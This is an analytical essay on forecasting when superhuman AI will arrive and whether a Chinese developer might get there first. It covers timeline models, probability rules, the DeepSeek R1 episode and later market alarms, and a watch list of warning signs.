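The Metaculus forecast date for general AI is now 31 months earlier than it was in October 2025. Over the same period, the date for weak AGI in Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved by only six weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares forecasts from five groups of experts and finds that every group has moved its dates earlier in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seem especially reliable.

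### How a model produces a date

The AI Futures Project published a simple version of its model in August 2026, and it shows where such dates come from. The model starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, and asks when uplift will be high enough for AI to replace all of a company's programmers. If uplift is u now, has to reach U, and doubles every T months in this sense, then

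months to wait = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Reaching the required uplift would then take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, from a study by the evaluation organisation METR. With that figure and the original doubling time, the date is April 2030. Forecasters who disagree only about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore give dates almost two years apart.

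The project also extrapolated the length of programming tasks that AI can complete and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated programmer, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The methods could therefore share the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

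In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, gave the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November the group's forecasts had moved again, and Lifland and colleagues all thought 2027 likely. METR had by then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

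Others read the same evidence differently. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. The length of research task that OpenAI's systems could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

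Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic. Both could therefore be right about the companies they studied. METR's range is also wide, and it includes progress at 1.3 times the old rate, which would hardly justify moving a forecast by a year.

### When a Chinese developer would arrive

Unless a Chinese developer gets there first, its date is the frontier's date plus the lag:

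Chinese date = frontier date + lag.

Suppose weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, the median Metaculus forecast, and superintelligence follows 28 months later, in January 2030. China would then reach superintelligence in May 2030 if it lags by four months and in November 2030 if it lags by ten, so the whole disagreement about the present lag changes the date by six months.

The time between weak AGI and superintelligence has a much larger effect. The frontier reaches superintelligence in May 2028 if that time is 8.5 months (the early quartile) and in June 2037 if it is 117 months (the late quartile). These dates are nine years apart, and half of the forecasters' probability lies outside this range.

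| Source of uncertainty | Size in months |
|---|---|
| How long companies keep finished models before release | About 2 |
| Which tests and tie rules measure the lag | 6 |
| One year's change in the Metaculus date for general AI | 31 |
| Middle half of the Metaculus forecast for general AI | 102 |
| Middle half of the forecast from weak AGI to superintelligence | 109 |
| Difference between the expert panel's AGI date and the Metaculus date for general AI | About 230 |
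| Middle half of the expert panel's forecast for AGI | 312 |

Independent uncertainties don't simply add up. If the frontier date has a standard deviation of σ_F and the lag has one of σ_L, the Chinese date has a standard deviation of

√(σ_F² + σ_L²).

If the standard deviation is five years for the frontier date and three months for the lag, the combined standard deviation is √(60² + 3²), or about 60.07 months. The uncertainty about the lag adds only about two days. Even if the standard deviation of the lag were two years, it would add less than five months. A researcher who wants a better estimate of China's arrival date should therefore spend most of their effort on when anyone will build superhuman AI, and very little on whether Chinese models are six or eight months behind.

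The lag matters more to someone who is confident that the frontier date is close. If superhuman AI arrives in the United States in 2027, a seven-month lag could push China's date into 2028. Governments also care about the lag itself, because only one country has the technology during that time.

Nobody knows whether today's lag would still apply at that level. It could grow if American companies keep their best systems in-house, where Chinese developers can't copy them, or shrink if spies steal one soon after it is built. The lag also probably depends on the date. If China makes large numbers of its own advanced chips in the 2030s, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, adding seven months to a frontier date of 2045 makes little sense.

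### Whether it would be first

The chance that a Chinese developer builds the first superhuman AI by the end of 2030 is the product of two others:

P(China first by 2030) = P(anyone by 2030) × P(the first is Chinese, if anyone gets there by 2030).

With 10% to 50% for the first factor and 5% to 20% for the second, the results are:

| | 5% chance that the first is Chinese | 20% chance that the first is Chinese |
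|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that anyone gets there by 2030 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% chance that anyone gets there by 2030 | 2.5% | 10% |

The highest answer is 20 times the lowest. The inputs are illustrative, and some well-informed people would choose numbers outside these ranges. Knowing the Chinese share exactly would only cut the spread from a factor of 20 to a factor of five, because the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about when superhuman AI will arrive.

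The expert panel's answers support a probability of 10% or lower that anyone reaches superhuman AI by 2030. They imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and superhuman AI is harder to achieve than AGI as defined in the survey. But the panel has already underestimated the pace of progress once. In the same survey, the experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

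The Metaculus medians, which add up to January 2030, support a figure near 50%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast might choose a higher figure, since a superhuman researcher could presumably speed up the remaining work. Naam's data are evidence against the high end of the range.

The shortage of chips is the main reason to choose 5% for the Chinese share. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute. Lin added that Chinese companies use most of their compute to meet daily demand, leaving little for research on the next generation of models. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be growing because American companies hold back many of their models. One speaker called even a 20% chance "highly optimistic".

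The date of arrival is another reason for a low figure. If superhuman AI comes by 2030, it will probably be because AI systems have taken over much of AI research. American companies have the most chips and the best unreleased systems for that work.

The forecast from AGI-Next is also the best support for a figure near 20%, although overtaking the American leaders is a different event from building superhuman AI first. The speakers also had some reason to sound pessimistic, since people who want more chips and research money benefit from stressing how little they have. Tang was much bolder in June, when discussing how soon China would match a particular American model.

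Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed with the other speakers. Yao thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to electric vehicles, where Chinese firms quickly became world leaders. But Yao said this would require changes, including better chipmaking and more willingness to take risks on new ideas. Chinese developers also want to automate AI research. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training".

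Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gives a rough ceiling on China's chance of being first. Its 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 74%, leaving 26% for Meta, xAI, every other American company and all of China. The 25% chance that China will have the largest model in 2035 is less useful, because a larger model need not be a better one and Chinese chipmakers will have had five more years by then.

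Multiplying 50% by 20% is harder to defend than the other combinations. The evidence for a high Chinese share mostly concerns the 2030s, while the evidence for an arrival by 2030 mostly concerns the speed of American companies. A long American halt would raise the Chinese share but also make it less likely that anyone gets there by 2030. A forecaster who finds fast progress plausible would more naturally multiply about 40% by about 6%, which gives roughly 2.4%.

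A forecast with a later deadline, or none, can be much higher. Suppose superhuman AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance of first arriving between 2031 and 2045, and that China would be first in 6% of the earlier cases and 30% of the later ones. The chance that China is first is then 2.4% by 2030 and about 14% (2.4% plus 12%) by 2045. Two people who say "2%" and "14%" might therefore hold the same view but be using different deadlines.

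### How little an unbroken American lead proves

No Chinese model has ever held the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023, and models released up to mid-August 2026 raised it on 17 later dates. OpenAI set 13 of these 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two. The leader appears to have stayed American since August. Zvi, in *AI #197*, named OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December.

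Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the 18th and early 19th centuries, proposed a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Start by treating every possible rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a success, each rate becomes less credible in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced no successes. The average of the remaining rates is

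∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2).

With 18 records, the chance that the next one is Chinese comes out at 1 in 20, or 5%.

The "rule of three" instead gives an upper limit, the highest rate at which 18 failures in a row would still be plausible, usually meaning a chance of at least 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, which is 17% here. The exact answer is 15%.

Both rules assume that the trials are independent, like throws of a die, and AI records clearly are not. GPT-5 Pro set a record two months after GPT-5, and o3-pro did so two months after o3. A company that has just taken the lead usually has the chips, staff and methods to extend it. The answer therefore depends on what counts as a trial:

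| What counts as a trial | Trials | Laplace's rule | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model that beat the previous record, including models released on the same day | 23 | 4% | 13% |
| Each date on which the record rose | 18 | 5% | 17% |
| Each unbroken run of records by one company | 10 | 8% | 30% |
| Each full year since GPT-4 | 3 | 20% | 100% |

The last row is the least precise, but it probably overstates the evidence least. More and better chips have been the main cause of the American lead throughout, so the 18 records are closer to one long observation than to 18 separate ones. If the US keeps that advantage, the next record will almost certainly be American, but the past records are of little use for predicting what would happen without it.

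Laplace's rule gives a much higher probability of a Chinese record over a longer period. The chance that the next m records are all non-Chinese as well is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). Since September 2024 the record has risen about seven times a year, so there may be about 30 more records by the end of 2030. The rule then gives a 19/49, or 39%, chance that all of them are non-Chinese and a 61% chance that at least one is Chinese, compared with 5% for the next record alone.

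I would not put much weight on 61% either. The rule starts by assuming that a Chinese success rate of 90% is as likely as one of 1%, which nobody who has looked at the chip figures believes. It would also give France or Brazil a 5% chance of setting the next record because, like China, they have never set one.

Near misses are more informative than a count of records. Of the Chinese models in Epoch's table, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came closest to the record on its release. It was 2.7 points short in July 2025, and its error range overlapped with the record holder's. Kimi K3, released a year later, was 5.2 points short of Claude Fable 5. A developer this close behind could take the record for a few weeks with one good release, but that would still be a long way from building superhuman AI first.

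### Sudden jumps and wrong models

Forecasting methods that work well for ordinary releases often handle rare events, such as leaps, badly. A common method draws a line through past scores and assumes that new scores will scatter around it in a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviation is two points. The margin in the suddenness test is six months of normal progress, which is about seven points, or 3.5 standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the chance of a score at least that far above the line is about 1 in 4,300.

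A fat-tailed distribution, such as Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives extreme results more probability than the bell curve does. With the same standard deviation of two points, this t-distribution gives the seven-point jump about one chance in 220. If 40 Chinese releases were independent, the chance of at least one such jump among them would be about 1% under the bell curve and 16% under the t-distribution. Ordinary results look much the same under both curves, so a short record can't show which is right.

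Epoch's own trend broke once in this way. Before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the frontier was rising by about six points a year. At that rate, the best model on 17 December 2024 should have scored about 134, and the upper end of Epoch's 90% range was 139. OpenAI's o1, released that day, scored almost 143, which put it more than a year ahead of the old trend. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year.

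Soon afterwards, the best Chinese score jumped from 133.1, set by DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024, to 139.7, set by DeepSeek's R1 less than four weeks later. At its current pace, the frontier would take almost six months to gain those 6.6 points. R1 still scored three points less than o1, so China made a jump of nearly the required size without taking the lead.

A forecaster can allow for some errors inside a model. For its current trend, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adds scatter from a t-distribution. This gives a 90% range of about 166 to 176 for the score of a new leading model at the end of 2026. The range covers errors in the scores and in the slope, but all 500 lines are straight, so the method can't estimate how likely the trend is to bend.

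Adjusting for what a model leaves out is largely a matter of judgement. Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an automated programmer by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Eli Lifland had made a similar correction to an earlier model, choosing 2030 when it predicted a superhuman programmer by December 2028. In August 2026 he was glad he had, but by November he thought AI would probably replace even the best researchers in 2027, earlier than both dates. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore widen a forecast towards earlier dates as well as later ones.

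A forecaster can protect against relying on a wrong model by giving several models weights and averaging their probabilities. Suppose she gives 80% of the weight to a model in which Chinese progress stays near its trend and a leap by 2030 has a 0.5% chance. She gives 15% to a model in which theft or a pooled state project is likely and the leap has a 10% chance. The last 5% goes to the possibility that both models are badly wrong, in which case she puts the chance at 30%. With these invented numbers, the overall probability is 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 3.4%. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the last two cases, which together have only a fifth of the weight.

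That makes the probability of a leap sensitive to how the models are weighted. Moving five percentage points of weight from the first model to the last raises the probability from 3.4% to 4.9%, and no amount of data on ordinary releases can show that the change is wrong. A forecaster who used only her favourite model would say 0.5% and claim more precision than she has.

Averaging models' dates instead of their probabilities can also produce a year that is unlikely under all of them. If one model predicts 2028 and another predicts 2050, for example, the average is 2039. A mixture of their probability distributions would still give weight to both the early and the late date.

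Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive also have fat tails, mostly on the late side. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 12% on superintelligence coming more than 600 months after weak AGI, although their median was 30 months. That 12% alone adds at least 72 months to the average wait. The AI Futures Project says its members may become less certain about their own forecasts if progress is slower than expected, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

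### Common mistakes with these numbers

People often quote a median without its range, which makes a forecast sound like a prediction for a particular month. The median Metaculus forecast for general AI is November 2030, but the forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of arriving after October 2036. Someone planning for 2030 alone would be unprepared in most of the futures they consider possible.

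Combining forecasts that use different definitions can produce contradictions. Adding 28 months to the weak AGI date, as in the arrival calculation above, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI, which is a less advanced system. The general AI question requires a system to assemble a model car. It had also drawn about 1,900 forecasters, compared with 357 for the superintelligence question. The sum is usable as a rough illustration, but nobody has made that forecast. Even if the definitions matched, the medians of two lopsided distributions don't generally add up to the median of the total.

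A forecast's title can also imply a stronger result than its rule requires. Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* describes a prediction market that resolves Yes if a Chinese model tops Arena's text ranking at any moment before the end of 2026, so a one-day lead in a popularity vote would be enough. Only 140 traders had taken part, with a total volume of about $13,000, so the forecast would be rather weak even if the rule were read correctly.

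People tend to drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027, a 60% forecast for that year that assumes no slowdown becomes 42%. People similarly repeat the expert panel's "2050" without the condition "if it happens before 2100".

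Another problem with the panel's question is that it asks when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. That date may differ from when AGI first exists, especially if some experts are slow to change their minds. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to correct one report after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

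Finally, people treat scenarios as predictions. Readers tend to judge *AI 2027*, which has a month-by-month plot, as if every event in it was expected to happen. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that detail makes a story less likely to come true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. If a scenario has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, so he thought the real timeline was about as likely to be slower as faster. China's role in the story adds more details that could each turn out differently, including the stolen model and the pooled chips.

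## Signs that would reveal a Chinese breakthrough

A forecaster who puts the chance of a Chinese leap by the end of 2030 at 3% should decide in advance what news would change that figure. Chinese developers and officials make news every week, and most of it would appear even if no leap were under way. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far a piece of news should move the forecast.

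### How a sign changes a forecast

Suppose a sign appears in 80% of periods when a leap is under way and in 20% of ordinary periods. If 3% of periods contain a leap, then 30 out of 1,000 periods contain one and 970 are ordinary. The sign appears in 24 of the periods with a leap and 194 of the ordinary ones. So when a forecaster sees the sign, the chance that a leap is under way is 24 in 218, or about 11%.

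The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign during a leap divided by its probability otherwise, here 80% / 20% = 4. Multiplying the initial odds of 3:97 by 4 gives 12:97, so the probability of a leap is now 12 / (12 + 97), or 11%. A leap remains unlikely because ordinary periods are so common that they produce about eight times as many appearances of the sign.

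The sign is missing from 6 of the 30 leaps and 776 of the 970 ordinary periods, so not seeing it lowers the forecast probability of a leap from 3% to about 0.8%.

A forecaster can check the 20% against the past few years, but the 80% is a guess because no Chinese leap has ever happened. The nearest real case is an American model, OpenAI's o1, which came out in late 2024, more than a year ahead of the old trend, and had leaked beforehand. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traced o1's method to Q*, which the press had described during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. This is only one case, so it can't show how often word of a leap gets out early.

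The length of time spent watching for a sign also matters. A sign with a 20% chance of appearing in any ordinary year has a 59% chance of appearing at least once in four ordinary years, if the years are independent. Someone who watches for four years and then applies a likelihood ratio of 4 overreacts badly, since the ratio for the whole period can't exceed 1.7 (1/0.59).

### Two signs with one cause

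Suppose Beijing stops AI researchers from travelling and in the same month a leading company stops publishing its model weights. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the two are independent, the ratios multiply to 16, and the forecast rises from 3% to 33%.

But both could follow from a single decision to keep Chinese technology away from foreigners. Once a forecaster has seen the travel limits, the closed weights are less of a surprise, leap or no leap. The second ratio has to take account of the first sign:

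P(closed weights, given travel limits and a leap) / P(closed weights, given travel limits and no leap).

If these probabilities are 90% and 75%, the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The forecast rises from 11% to 13%, far short of 33%. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds no information. Ten newspaper articles about one leaderboard likewise count as one sign.

### What the models can do

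High scores on questions that the developer has never seen are the best evidence of a breakthrough. CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Artificial Analysis all keep private questions, and they can usually report some results within days or weeks of a release, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3. This evidence arrives after the model has been built but before most of its effects.

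Leaked questions, a lucky run or an unusually large model can produce a high score without a breakthrough. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and thezvi thinks it will be a while before Moonshot can make that kind of move again. Luck is a poor explanation for a score far enough above the trend. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score for K3 with a 90% range about four points wide, so a jump of seven points, about six months of progress, would stand out.

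One sign would be a Chinese model solving a problem that no American model has solved. This would be hard to explain by distillation, because the Chinese model would have had no answer to copy. Mathematics is the best field in which to look for this sign, because specialists, and sometimes computer programs, can check a proof without access to the model. A developer could also publish a proof months before releasing the model that found it. Such a proof would not be conclusive, because human mathematicians may have done the difficult part, or an American company may have solved the problem without telling anyone. Chinese models were not close in July 2026. According to scaling01, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old OpenAI model, on FrontierMath.

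Unexplained cyber capability might appear before a model is released, because an intelligence service could use the model secretly. The victims and the security companies they hire would see it first, but they would struggle to tell whether a secret model was responsible, since skilled people can carry out very sophisticated attacks and a Chinese group could be misusing an American model. Simple attacks are now weak evidence, because four released American models and K3 have all completed the simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI use, although it has no active defenders. An attack would be informative only if it exceeded what every known model can do, and investigators might argue for months about whether it did.

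### Chips, buildings and electricity

Signs from inputs can come much earlier, because a developer needs the chips before it can train the model. If China pooled its chips, the first signs would probably be higher prices and slower services at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

American export controls now cause the same shortages and delays that pooling chips would. Z.ai has delayed a model, and DeepSeek lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. A forecaster who had assigned a high likelihood ratio to such shortages should have lowered it in November 2026, when the United States restricted rented compute. The pattern across companies might still help distinguish the two causes. The new rule should hurt Moonshot most because it depends heavily on foreign data centres, whereas pooling would take chips from the companies that own the most.

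A project with two thirds of China's roughly two million H100-equivalents would have about 1.3 million. That equals the chips in about 16 data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger, which would together draw about 2.8 gigawatts at Horinger's rate. Anyone who buys satellite images can watch buildings on that scale go up, along with their cooling equipment and power lines, many months before they are ready. But a data centre for ordinary customers looks the same from above, and China's plans to spread AI through its economy call for many of them. A new building may also stand half empty for lack of chips. Beijing could instead take over chips in existing buildings, although it would be hard to use chips at many sites for one training run.

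National electricity figures would not reveal the project. It would use less than a third of 1% of China's average output, and Qian notes that industry accounts for almost two thirds of the country's consumption. The local grid operator would see the demand, but it is unlikely to tell foreigners. Satellites that measure heat could help distinguish a busy building from an idle one, but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

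### Secrecy and state control

China's travel restrictions on its AI researchers may be a weaker sign of a breakthrough than they first appear. In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission for any foreign trip. By September, the rule covered the spouses and children of certain executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

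All of this has ordinary explanations. Beijing has restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and state executives for years. It was also angry that Meta had bought Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and ordered Meta to undo the deal. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh finds it unsurprising that China wants to keep its researchers when American companies offer them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that feared losing its best people would impose these limits even if its developers were a year behind. China tightened the limits twice in 2026, and no Chinese model took the lead.

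Keeping a model closed is no better a sign of a breakthrough. Chinese companies earn little from models that anyone can run for free, so they have a commercial reason to stop publishing weights. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Tom's Hardware reports that the model seems to have disappointed users, which we would not expect if Alibaba were hiding a breakthrough.

Closing models matters more because it makes the private tests harder to run. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own rented servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's institute planned to run its standard cyber comparison on K3 once Moonshot had released the weights. With a closed Chinese model, testers would have to send their private questions to the developer's servers, and the questions would soon become less private.

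If a well-known Chinese team that had published regularly suddenly stopped, and its members also disappeared from conferences, that would deserve attention. Chinese researchers currently publish a lot. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes documents Reuters reviewed in which Chinese researchers wrote openly about distillation, although Washington has threatened to punish it. Anyone who counts papers and job advertisements could notice a silence, but it would take perhaps six months because gaps between papers are normal. Fear of competitors could explain the silence just as well as a breakthrough.

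State control of companies takes too many forms to count as one sign. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests on to Claude, according to InternetUA. The investigation was a state intervention, but if the suspicion is correct, the case suggests Chinese dependence on American models. An order to hand over chips or staff to a national project would be far more informative than an investigation, a fine or a blocked sale.

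### What DeepSeek had shown before R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of these signs because so many people saw it as a leap. Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, the largest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market, according to 80,000 Hours.

DeepSeek had been giving public signs for months. Its V2 model started a price war among Chinese developers in 2024. In a July interview translated by MR Online, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the price war had happened by accident. In November DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online, with 50 free messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article in a specialist newsletter, described the model as comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview. In late December DeepSeek released V3, with downloadable weights and a paper that put the cost of its training run at about $5.6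 million.

Specialists noticed DeepSeek's preview. After it appeared, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an introduction to a translated interview with Liang, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". On LessWrong, the person who posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) had believed that Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think. One reader tried the preview on a few private questions and found that it matched o1-preview at school competition mathematics but understood a short story less well than the original GPT-4 had.

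Another commenter in the same discussion was not surprised. People usually said that China was six to twelve months behind, the commenter reasoned, so they should expect a partial Chinese copy of every American advance after that long. A new Chinese model should therefore be compared with the best Western model from six to twelve months earlier. This advice is easy to follow, and it would have prevented most of the later panic.

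Many other people who might have noticed did not. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in China's own AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. This is odd after a price war, but they may have seen DeepSeek as a cheap supplier rather than a leading developer. The RAND crowd's forecast of the chance that a Chinese model would rank in Chatbot Arena's top three even fell slightly in the month of the preview.

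### Why the markets were surprised

Investors had a week to study DeepSeek's R1 model, and a month to study the training cost of its V3 model, before share prices fell. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the popularity of DeepSeek's app had spread. Nvidia's shares fell 17% and an index of chip companies fell 9.1%. Public attention also took a week to peak. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) found that discussion of R1 on that social network was highest on 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American store.

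According to thezvi, several things coincided when DeepSeek released R1. People compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. The app was free and showed the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 kept hidden, so many users saw such reasoning for the first time. R1 also came out just before a series of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that the people who overreacted had missed many previous steps.

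In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written within days of the crash, Amodei also estimated the size of the advance. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold each year. A model as good as the American ones of nine to twelve months earlier should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he thought should have lowered its cost by another factor of two. An eightfold reduction would therefore have been normal progress, and he called V3's reported cost "on-trend at best". He considered V3 a more important innovation than R1, which had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed.

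Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, so other measurements are more persuasive. On Epoch AI's index, R1 improved on V3 by almost six months' worth of normal progress, but it still scored below o1. China's lag had been 14 months in May 2024, so investors were right to conclude that China had become a much closer competitor. But they mistakenly treated two-month-old evidence as news and took the shorter lag as a sign that China would soon lead.

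The signs above would have worked fairly well for DeepSeek. A forecaster who tested its November preview on new questions would have learned most of what investors learned in January. The input and conduct signs would not have helped, because DeepSeek did not need a giant new data centre and published more than its American competitors.

### The alarms over GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

There were two large alarms in the summer of 2026, the first after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year. thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* quotes users who went further. One called the model a "Deepseek-moment", and the researcher Jeremy Howard thought it at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

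GLM-5.2 looked less advanced on tests that were harder to prepare for. thezvi put it four to seven months behind and found that its results got worse as benchmarks became harder for a developer to target. CAISI judged it similar to an OpenAI model from six months earlier. That is close to the usual lag, so GLM-5.2 gave little reason to raise the probability of a leap.

Kimi K3 came out a month later, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article relied on Arena, where K3 led in web design and beat Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. Nvidia's shares fell again, by 4.6% between 15 and 17 July. Investors reacted almost immediately this time but much less strongly, perhaps because Moonshot had not claimed an unusually cheap training run, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out.

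How impressive K3 looked depended heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot published 35 results, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or agent work among them, and none of hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and an estimated 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. If we extend the trend lines, Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 on the first index and never on the second.

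thezvi noted that K3's score on Epoch's index lay on the existing Chinese trend. If so, K3 should have slightly lowered the estimated probability of a leap, because a leap would probably have produced a higher score. However, the score was unofficial, and a trend line based on a small number of Chinese releases could easily be off by a point or two. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 in the institutes' hacking tests, so the alarm was partly justified as a warning that Chinese models were improving quickly, though it was wrong about who led.

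A Chinese model that arrives on trend can still be dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised serious security concerns in April 2026, and scaling01 expects Chinese models to match it by about March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Governments have to prepare for such a model whether or not a Chinese developer makes a breakthrough.

### How alarms feed on selected evidence

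thezvi lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have become another DeepSeek moment, nine of them Chinese releases. Counting R1 and K3, that makes eleven Chinese releases in 18 months, with at least one in every quarter. If some Chinese release causes alarm in nearly every ordinary quarter, such an alarm is about as likely without a breakthrough as with one (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and a forecaster should ignore it and look at the test results.

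Part of the pattern comes from timing. Public attention peaks on the day of a release, when the lag is shortest, and almost nobody writes an article the day before, when it is longest.

Qian also sees a psychological cause. She argues that Americans who are anxious about losing a race seize on whatever evidence confirms their fear. They mistake a government plan for an achievement, a resource such as electricity for a useful capability, or a few researchers returning to China for a general movement. When benchmarks show China behind, they turn to something the benchmarks might have missed.

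Counting only the signs that appear can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster watches five independent signs, each with an 80% chance of appearing if there has been a breakthrough and a 20% chance if there hasn't. One appears and four do not. By Bayes' rule, updating on only the sign that appeared raises the probability of a breakthrough from 3% to 11%. Updating on all five multiplies the odds by 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1/64, which lowers the probability to about 0.05%. At least one of the five signs will appear in 67% of periods without a breakthrough, so a worried person can usually find something to point to.

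Qian's argument explains why people might believe in a Chinese lead without good evidence, but it can't show that no lead is coming. Reassuring evidence is also just as easy to select as alarming evidence. Someone who quoted only K3's hacking results would have made China look further behind than most other tests did. The best protection against both mistakes is to write down the signs and their thresholds before the next release.

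### A watch list

The likelihood ratios in this list are rough judgements. The last column shows what each sign, taken alone, does to a forecast of 3%.

| Sign | Threshold | When it comes | Likelihood ratio | 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private tests | A Chinese model equals the best American one on private tests from two separate organisations, and is seven ECI points above the Chinese trend | Days to weeks after release | 30 | 48% |
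| 2. Unsolved problems | A Chinese system solves, with a proof that outsiders have checked, three notable problems that American systems had tried and failed to solve | Possibly months before release | 10 | 24% |
| 3. Pooled chips | Two of China's largest technology companies each give up a quarter of their AI chips to a state project | A year or so before the model | 5 | 13% |
| 4. Cyber capability | A Chinese model completes the institutes' simulated attack in eight of ten attempts, or investigators agree that an attack exceeded every known model | Before or soon after release | 5 | 13% |
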